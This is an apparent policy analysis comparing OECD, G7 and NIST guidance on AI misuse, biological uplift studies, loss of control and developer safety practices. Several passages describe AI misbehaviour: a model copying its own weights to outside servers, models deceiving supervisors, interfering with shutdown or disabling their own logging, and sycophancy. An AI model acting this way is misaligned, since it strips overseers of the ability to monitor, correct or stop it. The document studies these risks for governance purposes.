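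The other experiment, in OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), had 100 participants. Half were biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and half were students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned people in each group to use the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. The experts' version of GPT-4 didn't refuse dangerous questions. Everyone worked on five written tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, and graders who didn't know which participants had used the model scored the answers out of 10.

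Experts with GPT-4 scored on average 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 points higher for completeness. Students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 and 0.41 points higher. None of these differences was statistically significant. OpenAI noted that a study of this size could detect only very large effects, and that sessions lasted at most five hours, a limit real attackers would not face. It still interpreted the results as a sign that GPT-4 "may increase experts' ability to access information about biological threats".

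"Minimal assistance" is therefore slightly more confident than the experiments justify. They showed that a large effect was unlikely, but could not distinguish a modest effect from none. The conclusion was also hard to check against real events. Walsh (2024) noted that March in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that there had been no reported cases of biological misuse involving AI, so researchers could test only parts of the process, such as planning. NIST did limit its conclusion to models "at the time these studies were conducted", and by July 2024 the models RAND had tested were already a year old.

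### What later tests found

By 2025 the results on knowledge and planning looked very different. The Virology Capabilities Test is a set of difficult questions about practical problems in virology. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that the leading model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on it, even in their own specialities. They also report that Anthropic saw notable uplift in trials on acquiring biological weapons with its Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 models. This uplift contributed to Anthropic's decision to give Claude Opus 4 a stricter safety designation.

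RAND itself published a paper that disagreed with the earlier reassurance, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025). Brent and McKelvey tested three models from 2024, the year of NIST's profile, and judged that all three gave accurate guidance on producing a live virus. They argue that safety assessments had put too much weight on *tacit knowledge*, the practical know-how that people supposedly cannot learn from written instructions. However, they assessed only the quality of the instructions and did not have beginners try to follow them.

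Two experiments published in February 2026 did involve beginners, using models from around mid-2025. Zhang and colleagues, mostly at the company Scale AI and the biosecurity group SecureBio, gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours allowed for some sets. Participants with models were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also did better than experts who worked without AI on three of the four sets with expert results. Almost 90% reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information from the models, despite the safeguards.

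The models often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help. The novices evidently weren't using the models to their full ability, so Zhang and colleagues may have measured less uplift than a skilled user could achieve.

The other experiment took place in a real laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with or without language models. For eight weeks, the participants attempted five tasks that together model the production of a virus. Nobody taught them the techniques, and the models ran without their usual safety filters. Of the 77 people with models, 4 completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without.

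The models did seem to help a little. Hong and colleagues found higher success rates with models in four of the five tasks, and people with models reached more of the intermediate steps. Pooling the results after the trial, they estimated that a model makes success in a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range, from 0.74 to 2.62, includes no effect. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single language model.

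The two 2026 results are compatible, because answering a hard question about a procedure differs from carrying it out. NIST's phrase "minimal assistance" no longer describes what models can offer someone seeking information. Its point about expertise and materials remains more accurate, at least for complete beginners using mid-2025 models. The trial provides little evidence about trained scientists or later models, and a benefit too small to detect among 153 people could still matter if many people tried.

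### The OECD's misuse clause

The OECD added a clause on misuse to principle 1.2 in May 2024. Under the revised text, "AI actors" should have safeguards, including human oversight, against risks from "uses outside of intended purpose, intentional misuse, or unintentional misuse". The safeguards should suit the context and the state of the art.

The clause is broad. A swindler who has a company's customer-service chatbot write fraudulent emails is misusing it intentionally. A nurse who mistakes a program's rough estimate for a diagnosis misuses the program unintentionally. A shop that uses sales-prediction software to decide whom to dismiss has gone outside the software's intended purpose, perhaps without meaning any harm. The clause also covers using a model to plan a biological attack or break into a power station's computers, and it would cover a kind of attack that nobody has thought of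 yet.

The OECD explained in its report to the Council that malicious actors might exploit AI for "cyber-attacks or mis and disinformation". That explanation does not mention weapons. The revision added a sentence on disinformation to principle 1.2, but it does not name cyberattacks, which it covers only as a form of misuse.

Elsewhere the changes are small. The OECD expanded "unreasonable safety risk" in principle 1.4 to "unreasonable safety and/or security risks", so the principle now covers an otherwise harmless system that an attacker can break into. The examples of risk in principle 1.5 include harmful bias, privacy, labour rights and intellectual property, along with safety and security in general.

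These provisions give developers almost no guidance on how to test a model. An uplift experiment needs a task, people to attempt it, a baseline to compare the model with, and a result that would count as worrying. The phrase "intentional misuse" specifies none of these. A developer could declare the principle satisfied after checking only whether a chatbot refuses to write a fraudulent email, without testing anything related to biology.

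This gap matters mainly for the few developers of frontier models, who get no additional guidance from the clause. A hospital with scheduling software loses little, because it has no reason to test the software for knowledge of pathogens.

### Specific names or general wording

Naming a capability is useful mainly because people can then measure it. RAND and OpenAI, for example, have tested something close to "lower barriers to entry" by comparing how far people get with and without a model. Outsiders can also notice when a company that has endorsed the G7 code publishes nothing about biological risk, a gap they could not spot if the code named only "misuse".

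NIST's decision to list biological weapons as a risk looks better now than it did in 2024, although its estimate of how much help models gave is out of date. The entry therefore only partly supports the common objection that specific guidance goes out of date. Guidance can name a capability and leave the current level of danger to documents that experts revise more often.

The more serious worry is that a list narrows people's attention. Mouton and colleagues warned that red-teaming with too narrow a focus protects against "a limited set of threats" and leaves a system open to those that nobody predicted. The G7 partly guarded against this by calling its actions "non-exhaustive" and asking developers to look for "other risks, whether accidental or intentional". A general clause like the OECD's covers unexpected risks better, but it doesn't make anyone responsible for looking for them.

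General wording is also easier for dozens of governments with different laws and industries to accept. The G7 shows that a smaller group can agree on specific dangers quickly, although it started from a list that leading companies had already accepted. It also conceded the words "as appropriate" to reach agreement, and it left important terms undefined. In an article on the code, Socol de la Osa proposes a common vocabulary for AI governance and more robust frameworks for managing risk.

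General wording was a defensible choice for a Recommendation that governments may not review again for five years. But the OECD has instructed its Digital Policy Committee to keep developing practical guidance on applying the principles. In that guidance, the committee could list the forms of misuse that frontier developers should test for, and update the list without asking governments to renegotiate the Recommendation.

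## What do they say about AI that people cannot control?

The OECD, the G7 and NIST say very little about AI that people cannot control, and less in their final texts than in the papers behind them. The OECD gave the risk of people losing control of AI as its reason for a new clause, but left that risk out of the clause. The G7 included one line about models that copy themselves. NIST has the most practical guidance on switching systems off, but it cut a phrase about misaligned goals from its list of risks after the draft.

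Misalignment does not always mean a loss of control, because people may still be able to switch the system off. The OECD and NIST wrote mainly about the power to stop a system, while the G7's line concerns something that could make this power useless.

### The OECD's override clause

In paragraph 51 of its 2024 report to the Council, the OECD proposed an addition to principle 1.4 in response to discussions about "humans losing control over AI systems". It called this a key topic at the UK's AI Safety Summit of November 2023, which produced the Bletchley Declaration, and at the summits then planned in Korea and France. The OECD described the addition differently in each place where it appears:

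| Place | Wording |
|---|---|
| Paragraph 51, the reason | "humans losing control over AI systems" |
| Paragraph 51, the proposal | mechanisms for a system to be "overridden, repaired, and/or decommissioned as needed" if it shows "undesired behaviour" or if it might "risk causing undue harm" |
| The report's conclusion on principle 1.4 | mechanisms "to retire AI systems" of this kind |
| The report's executive summary | "mechanisms to address potential harm or undesired behavior" |
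| Clause 1.4(b), as adopted | the proposal, with "as appropriate" and "safely" added |
| The OECD's summary of the 2024 changes | also has "by human interaction" |

A minister who read only the executive summary would have had no idea that the clause came out of a debate about losing control.

The clause is stronger than this history suggests. If people can override, repair or retire any system that misbehaves, they control it, regardless of the drafters' wording. The clause also covers "undesired behaviour" of any origin, whether a goal the system picked up in training, an ordinary bug or an intruder, so an operator whose trading program starts selling everything can stop it before finding out why. And because a system only has to "risk" causing harm, the operator can act before anyone gets hurt.

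By leaving out the reason for the clause, the OECD also left out any hint that the off switch might fail. Most software stops when its owner closes it, so a company could reasonably think it had met the clause by describing the off button in its manual. People worry about losing control of systems for which an off button might not be enough, for instance because a copy is running somewhere else or because the system has hidden what it is doing. A reader who knew the purpose of the clause would want evidence that the override works on the system in question. The word "ensure" arguably requires such evidence, but the clause does not mention the cases where it would be hard to get.

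The OECD also didn't specify who should provide the mechanisms. Principles 1.2 and 1.5 assign duties to "AI actors", whereas 1.4(b) states only that the mechanisms "should be in place". The omission matters once a developer publishes a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, because thousands of people can then run the model on their own machines. Each can delete their own copy, but the developer can no longer retire the model, and it is unclear whether anyone has failed to follow the clause.

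The OECD gave no reason for the words "as appropriate". They make some sense in a text that applies to every AI system, since a spell-checker has little need for an emergency override. But the OECD could have linked the duty to how capable or dangerous a system is, and instead it left readers to decide when the duty applies. The next clause, on information integrity, calls for mechanisms "where technically feasible". The OECD evidently thought that protecting information might sometimes be technically impossible, and it did not make the same allowance for overriding a system. That was reasonable for the products of 2024, but whether an override is feasible is the main question for the systems that prompted the clause.

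The word "safely" improves on the proposal. If a program is balancing the load on a power grid, shutting it off without a replacement could cause the blackout the operator wanted to prevent.

The phrase "by human interaction" appears only in the OECD's background note, which comes with a warning that such material does not necessarily reflect the official views of member countries. Under the clause itself, a second AI program that monitors the first and cuts it off would be enough. Allowing this makes sense because a program can react much faster than a person. But an organisation could then comply fully with 1.4(b) while relying entirely on the second program, with no person able to step in.

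### "Human oversight" and "alignment" in the OECD's texts

In principle 1.2, on rights, the OECD replaced "human determination" with "human agency and oversight". Oversight is closer to control, because it suggests someone who watches a system over time and can intervene, whereas determination suggests a single decision, such as a bank clerk overruling a program's refusal of a loan.

The OECD did not separately explain the change of wording. In its report, it called for human agency and oversight after a passage on people who repurpose AI systems, exploit them for cyberattacks or misuse them by accident. The new safeguard therefore mainly protects against what people might do with a system, and much less against what a system might do unprompted. But the OECD also listed "technical failures" and "unforeseen circumstances" among the causes of unintentional misuse, which stretches "misuse"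 to cover failures that happen when nobody has misused the system.

The term "alignment" has a similar problem. Governments had listed the "alignment of AI systems objectives and human values" among their policy priorities, yet the revised principles don't mention it. But the governments may not have meant what AI researchers mean by the term. Elsewhere in the same report, the OECD uses "values-alignment" for government initiatives that promote human rights, such as a French policy framework on facial recognition and an assessment of fundamental rights that Dutch public authorities must carry out when they use algorithms. A government with such programmes in mind could have thought that principle 1.2 already covered alignment.

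Researchers usually mean the more technical question of whether the objective a system acquired in training is the one its developers intended. The OECD's 2023 definition of an AI system allows for such a mismatch by including "implicit objectives", but none of the principles calls for checking for one.

### The G7 on models that copy themselves

One of the seven risks the G7 lists is that of models "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training other models". The G7 took the part about copying from the White House commitments and added the part about training.

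Developers routinely copy a trained model's files to serve more customers, and this is not dangerous in itself. The concern is that a model working as an agent, able to run commands and use the internet, might copy itself without permission. It would have to get hold of its own weights, move them off the developer's machines, and rent or break into other computers to run them on. It would then have to start the copy and keep it running. If it succeeded, switching off the original would not stop the copy, and the developer might not know where the copy was or how many others there were.

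Self-replication is more a problem of control than of misuse because, although a criminal could set it off on purpose, it could also happen without one. MIRI's *Comments on NIST AI 600-1, AI RMF* (2024) lists "covertly transferring their weights and code to less secure locations" among the model behaviours that would raise the risk of losing control. Others include sabotaging security systems to reduce oversight, manipulating users, and secretly improving their own capabilities. MIRI expects such behaviour to become more likely as systems get more capable, because acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown are useful steps towards almost any goal. For example, an agent whose only goal is to finish a long calculation has a reason to avoid being switched off halfway. Such subgoals are called *instrumentally convergent*.

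Models that train other models pose a less direct danger. A model that writes training examples or code for its successor could pass on its faults, including an unintended objective, and people would be less involved in shaping the result. But developers routinely use a large model to train a smaller, cheaper one, a method called distillation. The G7 didn't distinguish between a model that engineers use as a training tool and one that starts training a successor without being instructed to, so developers have to guess which one the line refers to.

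The G7 code asks developers to devote attention to self-replication in their tests "as appropriate", but it describes no test and does not specify which results should cause alarm. If a developer found that its model could complete every step of self-replication except renting a server, the code would not help it decide whether to continue. More importantly, the code contains nothing about overriding a system, shutting it down or keeping people in charge of it. Its nearest provisions are general calls for "appropriate mitigation" of the risks that tests reveal and "appropriate action" on risks that emerge after release.

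In action 4, the G7 asks developers to share information about "attempts by AI actors to circumvent safeguards". The OECD uses "AI actors" to mean people and organisations, so the phrase covers a customer who tricks a chatbot into ignoring its rules, but probably not a chatbot that gets round its restrictions unprompted.

Some of the G7's other measures would also help against self-replication, though they have a different purpose. Under the code, developers should test models in secure environments and limit access to model weights. The G7 intended the access limits to stop thieves and disloyal employees, but they would also prevent a model from copying its own weights if it had no access to them.

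The G7 text has no clause on shutdown. That is harder to excuse than it would be in the other two texts, because the G7 wrote only for organisations that develop the most advanced systems, the developers most likely to build a model that can copy itself. The G7 named this danger but offered no specific remedy. Six months later, the OECD included a specific remedy without naming the danger.

### The phrase NIST removed

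NIST's 2023 framework already had provisions on shutting systems down, which its 2024 profile could build on. The profile's April 2024 draft also mentioned misalignment. In its comments of 1 June, MIRI quoted "misalignment or mis-specification of goals" from the draft's entry on "Human-AI Configuration".

*Mis-specification* means giving a system the wrong goal or an incomplete one. If a manager tells a customer-service bot to minimise complaints, it might make the complaint form hard to find, which meets the stated goal but isn't what the manager wanted. MIRI defines misalignment more broadly, to include any case where a system's objectives, actions or behaviour don't match human values, intentions or expectations.

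MIRI wanted misalignment to be a separate category because it requires its own measurements and precautions, and because it can arise when no one is interacting with the system. The second reason is more important. "Human-AI Configuration" covers people and systems working together badly, as when a doctor trusts a program too much. An agent that runs overnight and deletes records to meet a storage target has no user who could trust it too much, so training staff wouldn't fix the problem.

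MIRI therefore proposed to divide the entry in two, and listed what each half should contain:

| | Human-AI Configuration | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's draft, April 2024 | includes "misalignment or mis-specification of goals" | no separate category |
| MIRI's proposal, June 2024 | aversion to algorithms, over-reliance, treating systems as human, emotional entanglement | unwanted goal-directed behaviour, badly specified goals, deception, manipulation, power-seeking and related risks |
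| NIST's final text, July 2024 | the same subjects as in MIRI's proposal | no separate category |

NIST in effect carried out half of MIRI's plan. It removed misaligned goals from the Human-AI Configuration category but did not give them a category of their own. The final definition covers only the subjects MIRI wanted to leave there, all of which are effects on people: wrongly treating the system as a person, aversion to it, over-reliance on it, or emotional entanglement with it. NIST gave no reason in the profile for removing the phrase and did not indicate whether it was responding to MIRI.

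The final definition of Human-AI Configuration also omits deception, which MIRI had put under misalignment. NIST discussed it under confabulation, the entry on confident false statements. It warned there that a language model could falsely claim to be human, and said that how far such models can deceive people was an emerging area of study. But it explained confabulation as a natural result of how these models work, since they predict likely words and some likely words are false. A model that gives a false report to pass a test has a different problem. Better word prediction would not necessarily make it more honest, and might make its false reports more convincing.

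NIST's reference list includes two works on this kind of deception. One is *Large language models can strategically deceive their users when put under pressure*, a technical report from 2023, and the other is a 2024 survey of examples of AI deception. NIST links to many of its sources in the body of the profile, but not to these two. They may be left over from a passage that NIST deleted, but the missing links are weak evidence of this because other works on the list also have none, such as a 2012 newspaper article on how companies learn their customers' secrets.

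### What NIST took from MIRI's comments

NIST rejected the new category but seems to have used some of MIRI's other suggestions. Two sentences on safeguards are the same in both documents apart from abbreviations. They advise organisations to review a system's guardrails regularly, especially in novel circumstances, and to look again at the reasons for first judging it safe to deploy. Several other actions in the final profile resemble MIRI's wording closely, with small changes that matter for control:

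| Subject | MIRI's suggestion | NIST's final text |
|---|---|---|
| Use in a new domain | a warning system, for example for when the AI "has gained access to new information or capabilities" | the warning system, without the example |
| Getting round safeguards | evaluate the system "for its ability to circumvent security and safety measures" | evaluate "vulnerabilities to possible circumvention of safety measures" |
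| Checking safeguards | verify that "security and safety measures are still effective" | verify that "security measures remain effective" |
| Deactivation | possible "when necessary, even in the face of strong incentives to the contrary" | possible "when necessary" |

NIST didn't credit individual commenters in the profile, so the similar wording is the only sign of borrowing.

The second row shows the biggest change. MIRI's version describes a system that gets round its safeguards, as when an agent disables the software that records its actions, while NIST's describes somebody exploiting a system's weaknesses, as when a user finds a prompt that makes a chatbot ignore its rules. The word "vulnerabilities" and the risks NIST tagged the action with (weapons and information security) suggest an outside attacker, though NIST's sentence could be read as covering both cases.

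The example that NIST dropped from the first row is of the same kind. NIST's wording fits a company that built a chatbot for cooking questions and finds that customers use it for medical advice. MIRI also meant a system that has itself gained something new, such as access to a database it couldn't read before.

NIST left out other suggestions altogether. MIRI wanted developers to test whether a system can "evade or manipulate evaluations", run red-teaming exercises that treat the system as an adversary, and measure whether operators understand what the system is doing. For a system capable of large-scale harm, MIRI wanted developers to make an affirmative case that continuing is safe before they went on, so that critics would not have to prove danger. NIST kept the idea that safeguards can fail, but omitted nearly everything that depends on a system working against the people in charge of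 it.

### NIST on switching systems off

NIST gave more practical advice on shutdown than the OECD or the G7. Under the NIST profile, organisations should plan how to halt the development or deployment of a system that poses unacceptable risk. They should set specific criteria for deactivating a system and review them regularly. Staff should know how to refer an incident to the people who can decide on a shutdown, and the organisation should plan how to tell users why the system is being withdrawn and what they can use instead. NIST extended this last point to open-source models, a case the OECD's clause leaves unclear.

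NIST also changed its description of when a risk is unacceptable. One example in the 2023 framework was that "catastrophic risks are present", which the profile changed to "large-scale risks could occur". "Large-scale" is milder than "catastrophic", but "could occur" sets a lower bar than "are present", so the new wording probably covers more cases.

These actions address cases where an organisation fails to switch off an AI system because nobody has set the criteria, nobody knows whom to call, or the organisation depends on the system, as when a hospital has no other way to schedule its operations. These were the realistic obstacles for nearly every system in use in 2024. NIST did not suggest testing whether a system would interfere with its own shutdown, which is the obstacle at issue in the debate about losing control of AI.

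MIRI's point about incentives is that a company might keep a dangerous system running because customers pay for it or because too much depends on it. NIST deleted the reference to incentives, but its own text gives the point some support. In the next action, NIST tells organisations to consider users' emotional attachment to a system when they retire it. Elsewhere it advises customers to check their contracts and avoid the "arbitrary or capricious termination" of AI services that are critical to them. This is sensible for the customer, and it shows how much pressure there can be on a supplier not to shut a system down.

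### Traces in the rest of the profile

The word "misalignment" appears once in the final profile, in an appendix where NIST wrote that rules on acceptable use can reduce the risks of misuse and of "misalignment between systems and users". Here NIST treats misalignment as a mismatch between a tool and its users that an employer can lessen with better rules for staff.

"Alignment" appears more often, usually in the everyday sense of agreement with a company's or society's values. In one action that comes close to the researchers' meaning, NIST says organisations should use interpretability methods (ways of finding out how a model arrives at its outputs) to "verify alignment with intended purpose". A developer could use these methods to check whether a model has learned the intended goal. But NIST tagged the action with information integrity and harmful bias, so a reader who collects only the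 actions on security or human-AI configuration will miss it.

Other possible references to uncontrollable AI are harder to interpret. NIST listed "autonomous agents" among security threats, between reverse engineering and model theft, without explanation. It also advised developers of highly capable models to evaluate "whether the model may misuse" information about weapons. Read literally, this means the model itself might misuse the information. The wording is probably just loose, since the rest of the profile treats misuse as something people do.

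One of NIST's actions is for organisations to record the cases in which human operators override a system's decisions. These records would be a good way to notice a system drifting from its purpose, but NIST asks organisations only to check whether the overrides had to do with content provenance, one of its working group's four topics.

NIST's companion draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), does not obviously fill the gap. As its title indicates, it is about misuse, which requires a person with bad intentions or at least bad judgement, whereas a misaligned system can do harm without such a person.

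### The shortened definition of dual-use models

The executive order that commissioned NIST's profile did mention the evasion of human control, in its definition of a "dual-use foundation model". The definition covers how developers build such a model and how widely people can apply it. It also requires that the model perform well, or be easy to modify so that it performs well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gives three examples of such tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to produce CBRN weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

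In its first footnote, NIST quoted only the first part of the definition of "dual-use". The quotation ends with a full stop after "a wide range of contexts", with nothing to show that the original sentence continues. Because it leaves out the second, harmful use, the quoted part describes any large language model trained on broad data with at least tens of billions of parameters, however harmless.

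The shortened quotation doesn't show that NIST was avoiding the subject of control, because it also leaves out weapons and cyberattacks, which NIST discussed at length. The footnote was only meant to explain what kind of model the profile covers. But the profile includes weapons and cyberattacks among its twelve risks a few pages later, and it never mentions the evasion of human control.

### The rule against "speculative risks"

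NIST has a rule of covering only risks for which there is empirical evidence, but it did not give that rule as its reason for removing the phrase on misalignment. The rule is still worth testing, because it also limits what NIST can add later.

There is a good case for this rule. NIST is a measurement agency, and its advice is most useful when organisations can carry it out and check the result. It described the science of AI measurement and safety as generally immature, so if it had suggested testing for power-seeking, most readers would have looked for a test that didn't exist. Most readers also don't build frontier models, and a bank choosing a chatbot already has some 200 actions to consider. Without the rule, NIST would also have had to decide which of many predictions about future AI to believe.

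MIRI conceded that current systems "lack many capabilities" that would make misalignment seriously dangerous, and that the risks "may seem speculative". But it replied that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were already monitoring those risks.

The main objection is that waiting for conclusive evidence might mean waiting until a system that nobody can stop has already caused a disaster. With a problem such as bad legal advice from a chatbot, NIST can study the cases and publish guidance the following year.

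NIST also didn't apply the rule consistently. It kept the entry on CBRN weapons and warned of disinformation from "future GAI models trained on new data modalities", meaning new kinds of data. These warnings were reasonable, but they show that the rule allowed some discussion of future dangers, and a short entry on loss of control would have been no more speculative.

In any case, the rule does not justify removing the phrase from the draft, because misaligned goals were not speculative in 2024. MIRI's example was *sycophancy*, the tendency of chatbots to tell people what they want to hear, which researchers had already documented in leading models. MIRI also cited research on systems that learned a substitute for the intended goal in training and kept pursuing it when the two no longer matched. The recommendation algorithm in the Berkeley researchers' 2022 letter is an even more familiar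 case. The rule could support leaving out models that escape onto other servers, but the phrase referred only to misaligned or badly specified goals, for which there was plenty of evidence.

The kind of empirical evidence NIST asked for has since grown to include more serious behaviour. In 2025 and 2026, developers and outside researchers reported tests in which models deceived the people supervising them, got round restrictions or interfered with attempts to shut them down. Most of these results come from artificial situations that researchers set up to provoke such behaviour, so they don't establish how often it happens in ordinary use. Models that recognise a test may also behave differently in it, which makes both good and bad results harder to interpret.

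NIST promised that future revisions would add risks as evidence for them emerged. Its publication record, last updated in April 2026, still lists the July 2024 edition.

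## What do they ask developers to do?

The G7 published the fullest set of safety practices for makers of frontier models, but qualified many of them with phrases such as "as appropriate". NIST gave more detailed suggestions and is the only one of the three to recommend a plan for halting development. The OECD kept to general duties, and in 2024 it moved the most practical ones from its principle on safety to the one on accountability. None of the three set a *capability threshold*, which is a predefined level of ability or risk at which a developer must add safeguards or stop.

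### The G7's first six actions

Most of the safety practices in the G7 code are in the first six of its eleven actions. Under action 1, developers should use "internal and independent external testing", including red-teaming. A company's own testers know the model best, but their employer wants to launch it, so outsiders are a useful check. The G7 didn't define "independent", so a consultancy that the developer chooses and pays would probably count, even if its contract let the developer keep bad results secret.

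The G7 asked developers to test at "several checkpoints", in particular before release, but left the number and timing open. A developer that finds a dangerous ability halfway through training can still change its plans before spending the rest of the money. The G7 also wanted developers to fix the problems they find and to keep records of the data, processes and decisions behind each system.

Under Action 2, developers should watch for vulnerabilities, incidents, new risks and misuse after release, and act on what they find. The G7 only "encouraged" them to keep records of reported incidents and to consider "bounty systems, contests, or prizes" for outsiders who report flaws.

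Under action 3, developers should publish a report on every "significant" new release, covering the safety evaluations, the system's abilities and limits, its effects on society and the results of red-teaming. The G7 didn't define "significant", and a model that a company uses only internally may not count as a release. People outside the company might never hear of such a model, even if it were the company's most capable.

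Action 4 could partly fill this gap. Developers should share information with one another, governments, civil society and researchers, including on "dangerous intended or unintended capabilities". The word "unintended" is useful because, if a company trains a model to write software and discovers that it is also good at hacking, rivals with similar models would want to know. The G7 set no deadline, though, and added that reporting should "safeguard intellectual property rights". A company could cite this to withhold an evaluation that reveals how it built the model.

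Under the G7's action 5, developers should write and publish policies for managing risk, update them regularly and train their staff to follow them. Publication is the most valuable part because it lets outsiders compare what a company does with what it promised. The G7 said little about what the policies must contain, and a policy that never mentions stopping development or deployment would meet the requirement.

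Action 6 is about security, above all that of model weights. A thief who copies the weights gets the model without the developer's filters and monitoring. The G7 called for physical security, cybersecurity, limited access to the weights and regular reviews. It also asked developers to run a "robust insider threat detection program", with the same level of protection they give their most valuable trade secrets.

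That benchmark is practical because a company already knows how it protects its secrets, but the protection then depends on a model's commercial value rather than its danger. An old model that no longer earns money could still help someone build a weapon. The G7 also aimed these measures at "unsanctioned" release, so a developer may still choose to publish its weights.

### What the hedges do

Five qualifying phrases occur 14 times in actions 1 to 6:

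| Phrase | Uses | What it qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| "as appropriate" | 6 | which risks to test for; updating reports; helping users interpret outputs; sharing information; telling public authorities; using a risk management framework |
| "where appropriate" | 4 | dealing with incidents and misuse; channels for reporting flaws; adopting shared standards; publishing privacy policies |
| "where feasible" | 2 | managing risks throughout a system's life |
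| "as and when appropriate" | 1 | using systems as intended and monitoring them |
| "commensurate to the level of risk" | 1 | the same |

In the preamble, the G7 also asked organisations to follow all eleven actions in a manner "commensurate to the risks", so the effort expected of a developer rises or falls with the danger. A university with a modest language model can test it lightly, but a company training the most capable model in the world should test more thoroughly. However, developers learn how dangerous a model is largely by testing it, so a developer that expects little danger will test little and may miss serious risks.

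"Where feasible" is a narrower exception, because it covers only what a developer cannot do. For example, a developer that has published a model's weights can't monitor every copy.

"As appropriate" gives developers the most freedom, because it comes with no criterion. Under action 4, they should inform public authorities "as appropriate", so a government may hear about a dangerous capability only if the company considers it appropriate. Some discretion is reasonable, because a detailed public account of how a model helps with a pathogen could be dangerous. But the G7 could have stated that one exception, which would have given developers much less freedom to withhold other information.

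Counting phrases gives only a rough idea of how firm the code is, since verbs such as "encouraged" and "endeavor" also soften it. Still, Action 6 has none of the five phrases, although it calls for an "appropriately secure" environment. The G7 perhaps had little need to soften this action, because the theft of a model hurts its owner first. The G7 also attached none of the phrases to its calls for independent testing and public reports, the two practices that help outsiders most.

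### Is "not acceptable" a stopping rule?

In the preamble, the G7 came close to a prohibition by calling it "not acceptable" to develop or deploy advanced systems in ways that pose "substantial risks". This wording covers development, so a company could breach it with a model it never releases.

The sentence would work as a stopping rule only if people could recognise its trigger and somebody had to check for it at a particular point. The trigger is "substantial" risk, which the G7 did not define. In action 1, the G7 used a different standard, that systems should not pose "unreasonable" risks. A model that speeds up vaccine research but also helps people make pathogens might pose a substantial risk that its developer considers reasonable.

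The G7 also ruled out certain ways of developing and deploying systems, rather than the systems themselves. A developer whose model can give advice on weapons could therefore argue that its deployment is acceptable because a filter blocks the dangerous questions. This is fair if the filter works, but the code of conduct contains no standard for how well it has to work.

The code comes closest to addressing whether a system should be released in action 3, where the G7 mentioned red-teaming to evaluate a system's "fitness for moving beyond the development stage". This implies that some systems are unfit and should stay in development. But the phrase is part of a list of things to publish, so a developer that released a model despite alarming results would comply with action 3 if it published those results.

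It is also unclear whose judgement counts. Habuka and Socol de la Osa describe the risk management provisions in the G7's guiding principles as reducing risks to a level that "relevant stakeholders deem acceptable". The code says developers should work with others on assessing and reducing risks, but it gives nobody outside the company a vote on whether to go ahead. Critics can quote the sentence in the preamble against a reckless developer, but it doesn't specify when developers should stop.

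### How NIST organised its suggestions

NIST gave every suggested action in its generative AI profile a code. The first two letters show the function, which is Govern (GV), Map (MP), Measure (MS) or Manage (MG). In GV-1.3-007, "1.3" refers to an outcome in the 2023 framework, that an organisation can determine how much risk management it needs, and "007" marks the seventh action under that outcome. NIST tagged this action with three risks: weapons, information security and information integrity.

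The profile has 212 actions: 58 under Govern, 39 under Map, 72 under Measure and 43 under Manage. NIST did not expect any organisation to carry out all of them, and said that actions for developers may not suit companies that only use a model. But it listed the relevant kinds of staff for each outcome, not for each action, so readers have to work out which actions are meant for developers.

### One risk from definition to action

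For example, NIST defined the risk of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons as easier access to harmful information or design capabilities related to them. It linked this risk to two of its characteristics of trustworthy AI, "safe" and "explainable and interpretable", and then to 31 actions.

Thirteen of the 31 actions come under Govern. Before developing a model that will be very good at chemistry, for example, a company should have a plan for testing the model periodically and a policy for responding to the results (GV-1.3-003). It should also involve national security professionals (GV-2.1-004) and arrange independent evaluations in proportion to the risk (GV-3.2-001).

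NIST also said the company should protect whistleblowers (GV-2.1-005), whom neither the G7 nor the OECD mentioned. It limited this to people who report a breach of the law, harm that has already happened, or a risk to public safety that is "specific and empirically well-substantiated". An employee who has seen one alarming test result might not meet that standard.

Four actions come under Map. Among them, the company should identify foreseeable illegal uses that would exceed its risk tolerance (MP-1.1-004) and set data collection rules that take account of "inappropriate CBRN information" (MP-4.1-005). For example, if the training data includes papers on making nerve agents, the company has to decide whether to keep them.

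Nine actions fall under Measure. The company should check the training data for information about weapons (MS-2.6-002) and verify that the finished system properly handles requests for help making them (MS-2.6-006). It should also try new ways of measuring the risk while keeping the model accurate (MS-1.1-005).

The last five are under Manage. The company should take reasonable measures to find weapons information in the training data and, where appropriate, remove it (MG-3.1-004). After release, it should keep monitoring the system (MG-4.1-002). If a pre-trained model performs outside the limits the company has set, the company should retrain or retire it (MG-3.2-009).

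This is a sensible sequence, and much more than the G7 offered on the same risk. But the actions do not fully cover NIST's own description of the risk. NIST recommended monitoring whether AI systems have access to relevant data and tools, which matters if a model can order chemicals or run laboratory equipment. None of the 31 actions addresses this directly. The closest one lists dependencies on other IT systems among the factors for sorting systems by risk. The actions also do not mention the specialised biological design tools that NIST warned about.

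NIST didn't suggest that developers run uplift experiments like the RAND and OpenAI ones it had relied on for its own assessment. In an appendix, it described field tests, including randomised experiments, but these were for studying how people use AI-generated information in general.

NIST also labeled two of the 31 actions "CBRN Information and Capability" instead of using the risk's proper name, "CBRN Information or Capabilities". A company that searches the profile for the proper name will miss both actions, one of which is GV-1.3-007, the plan to halt development.

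### NIST on the quality of tests

NIST was more specific than the G7 about who should do the testing. It said that people who run red-teaming and similar exercises should not have worked directly on developing the same model (MS-1.3-003). This independence is modest, since the company's other employees can still do the testing, but a company can check whether it has complied. NIST also recommended recording the instructions that red-teamers receive (MS-2.8-002). This helps readers interpret the results, because a team told to look only for offensive language will not find much about weapons.

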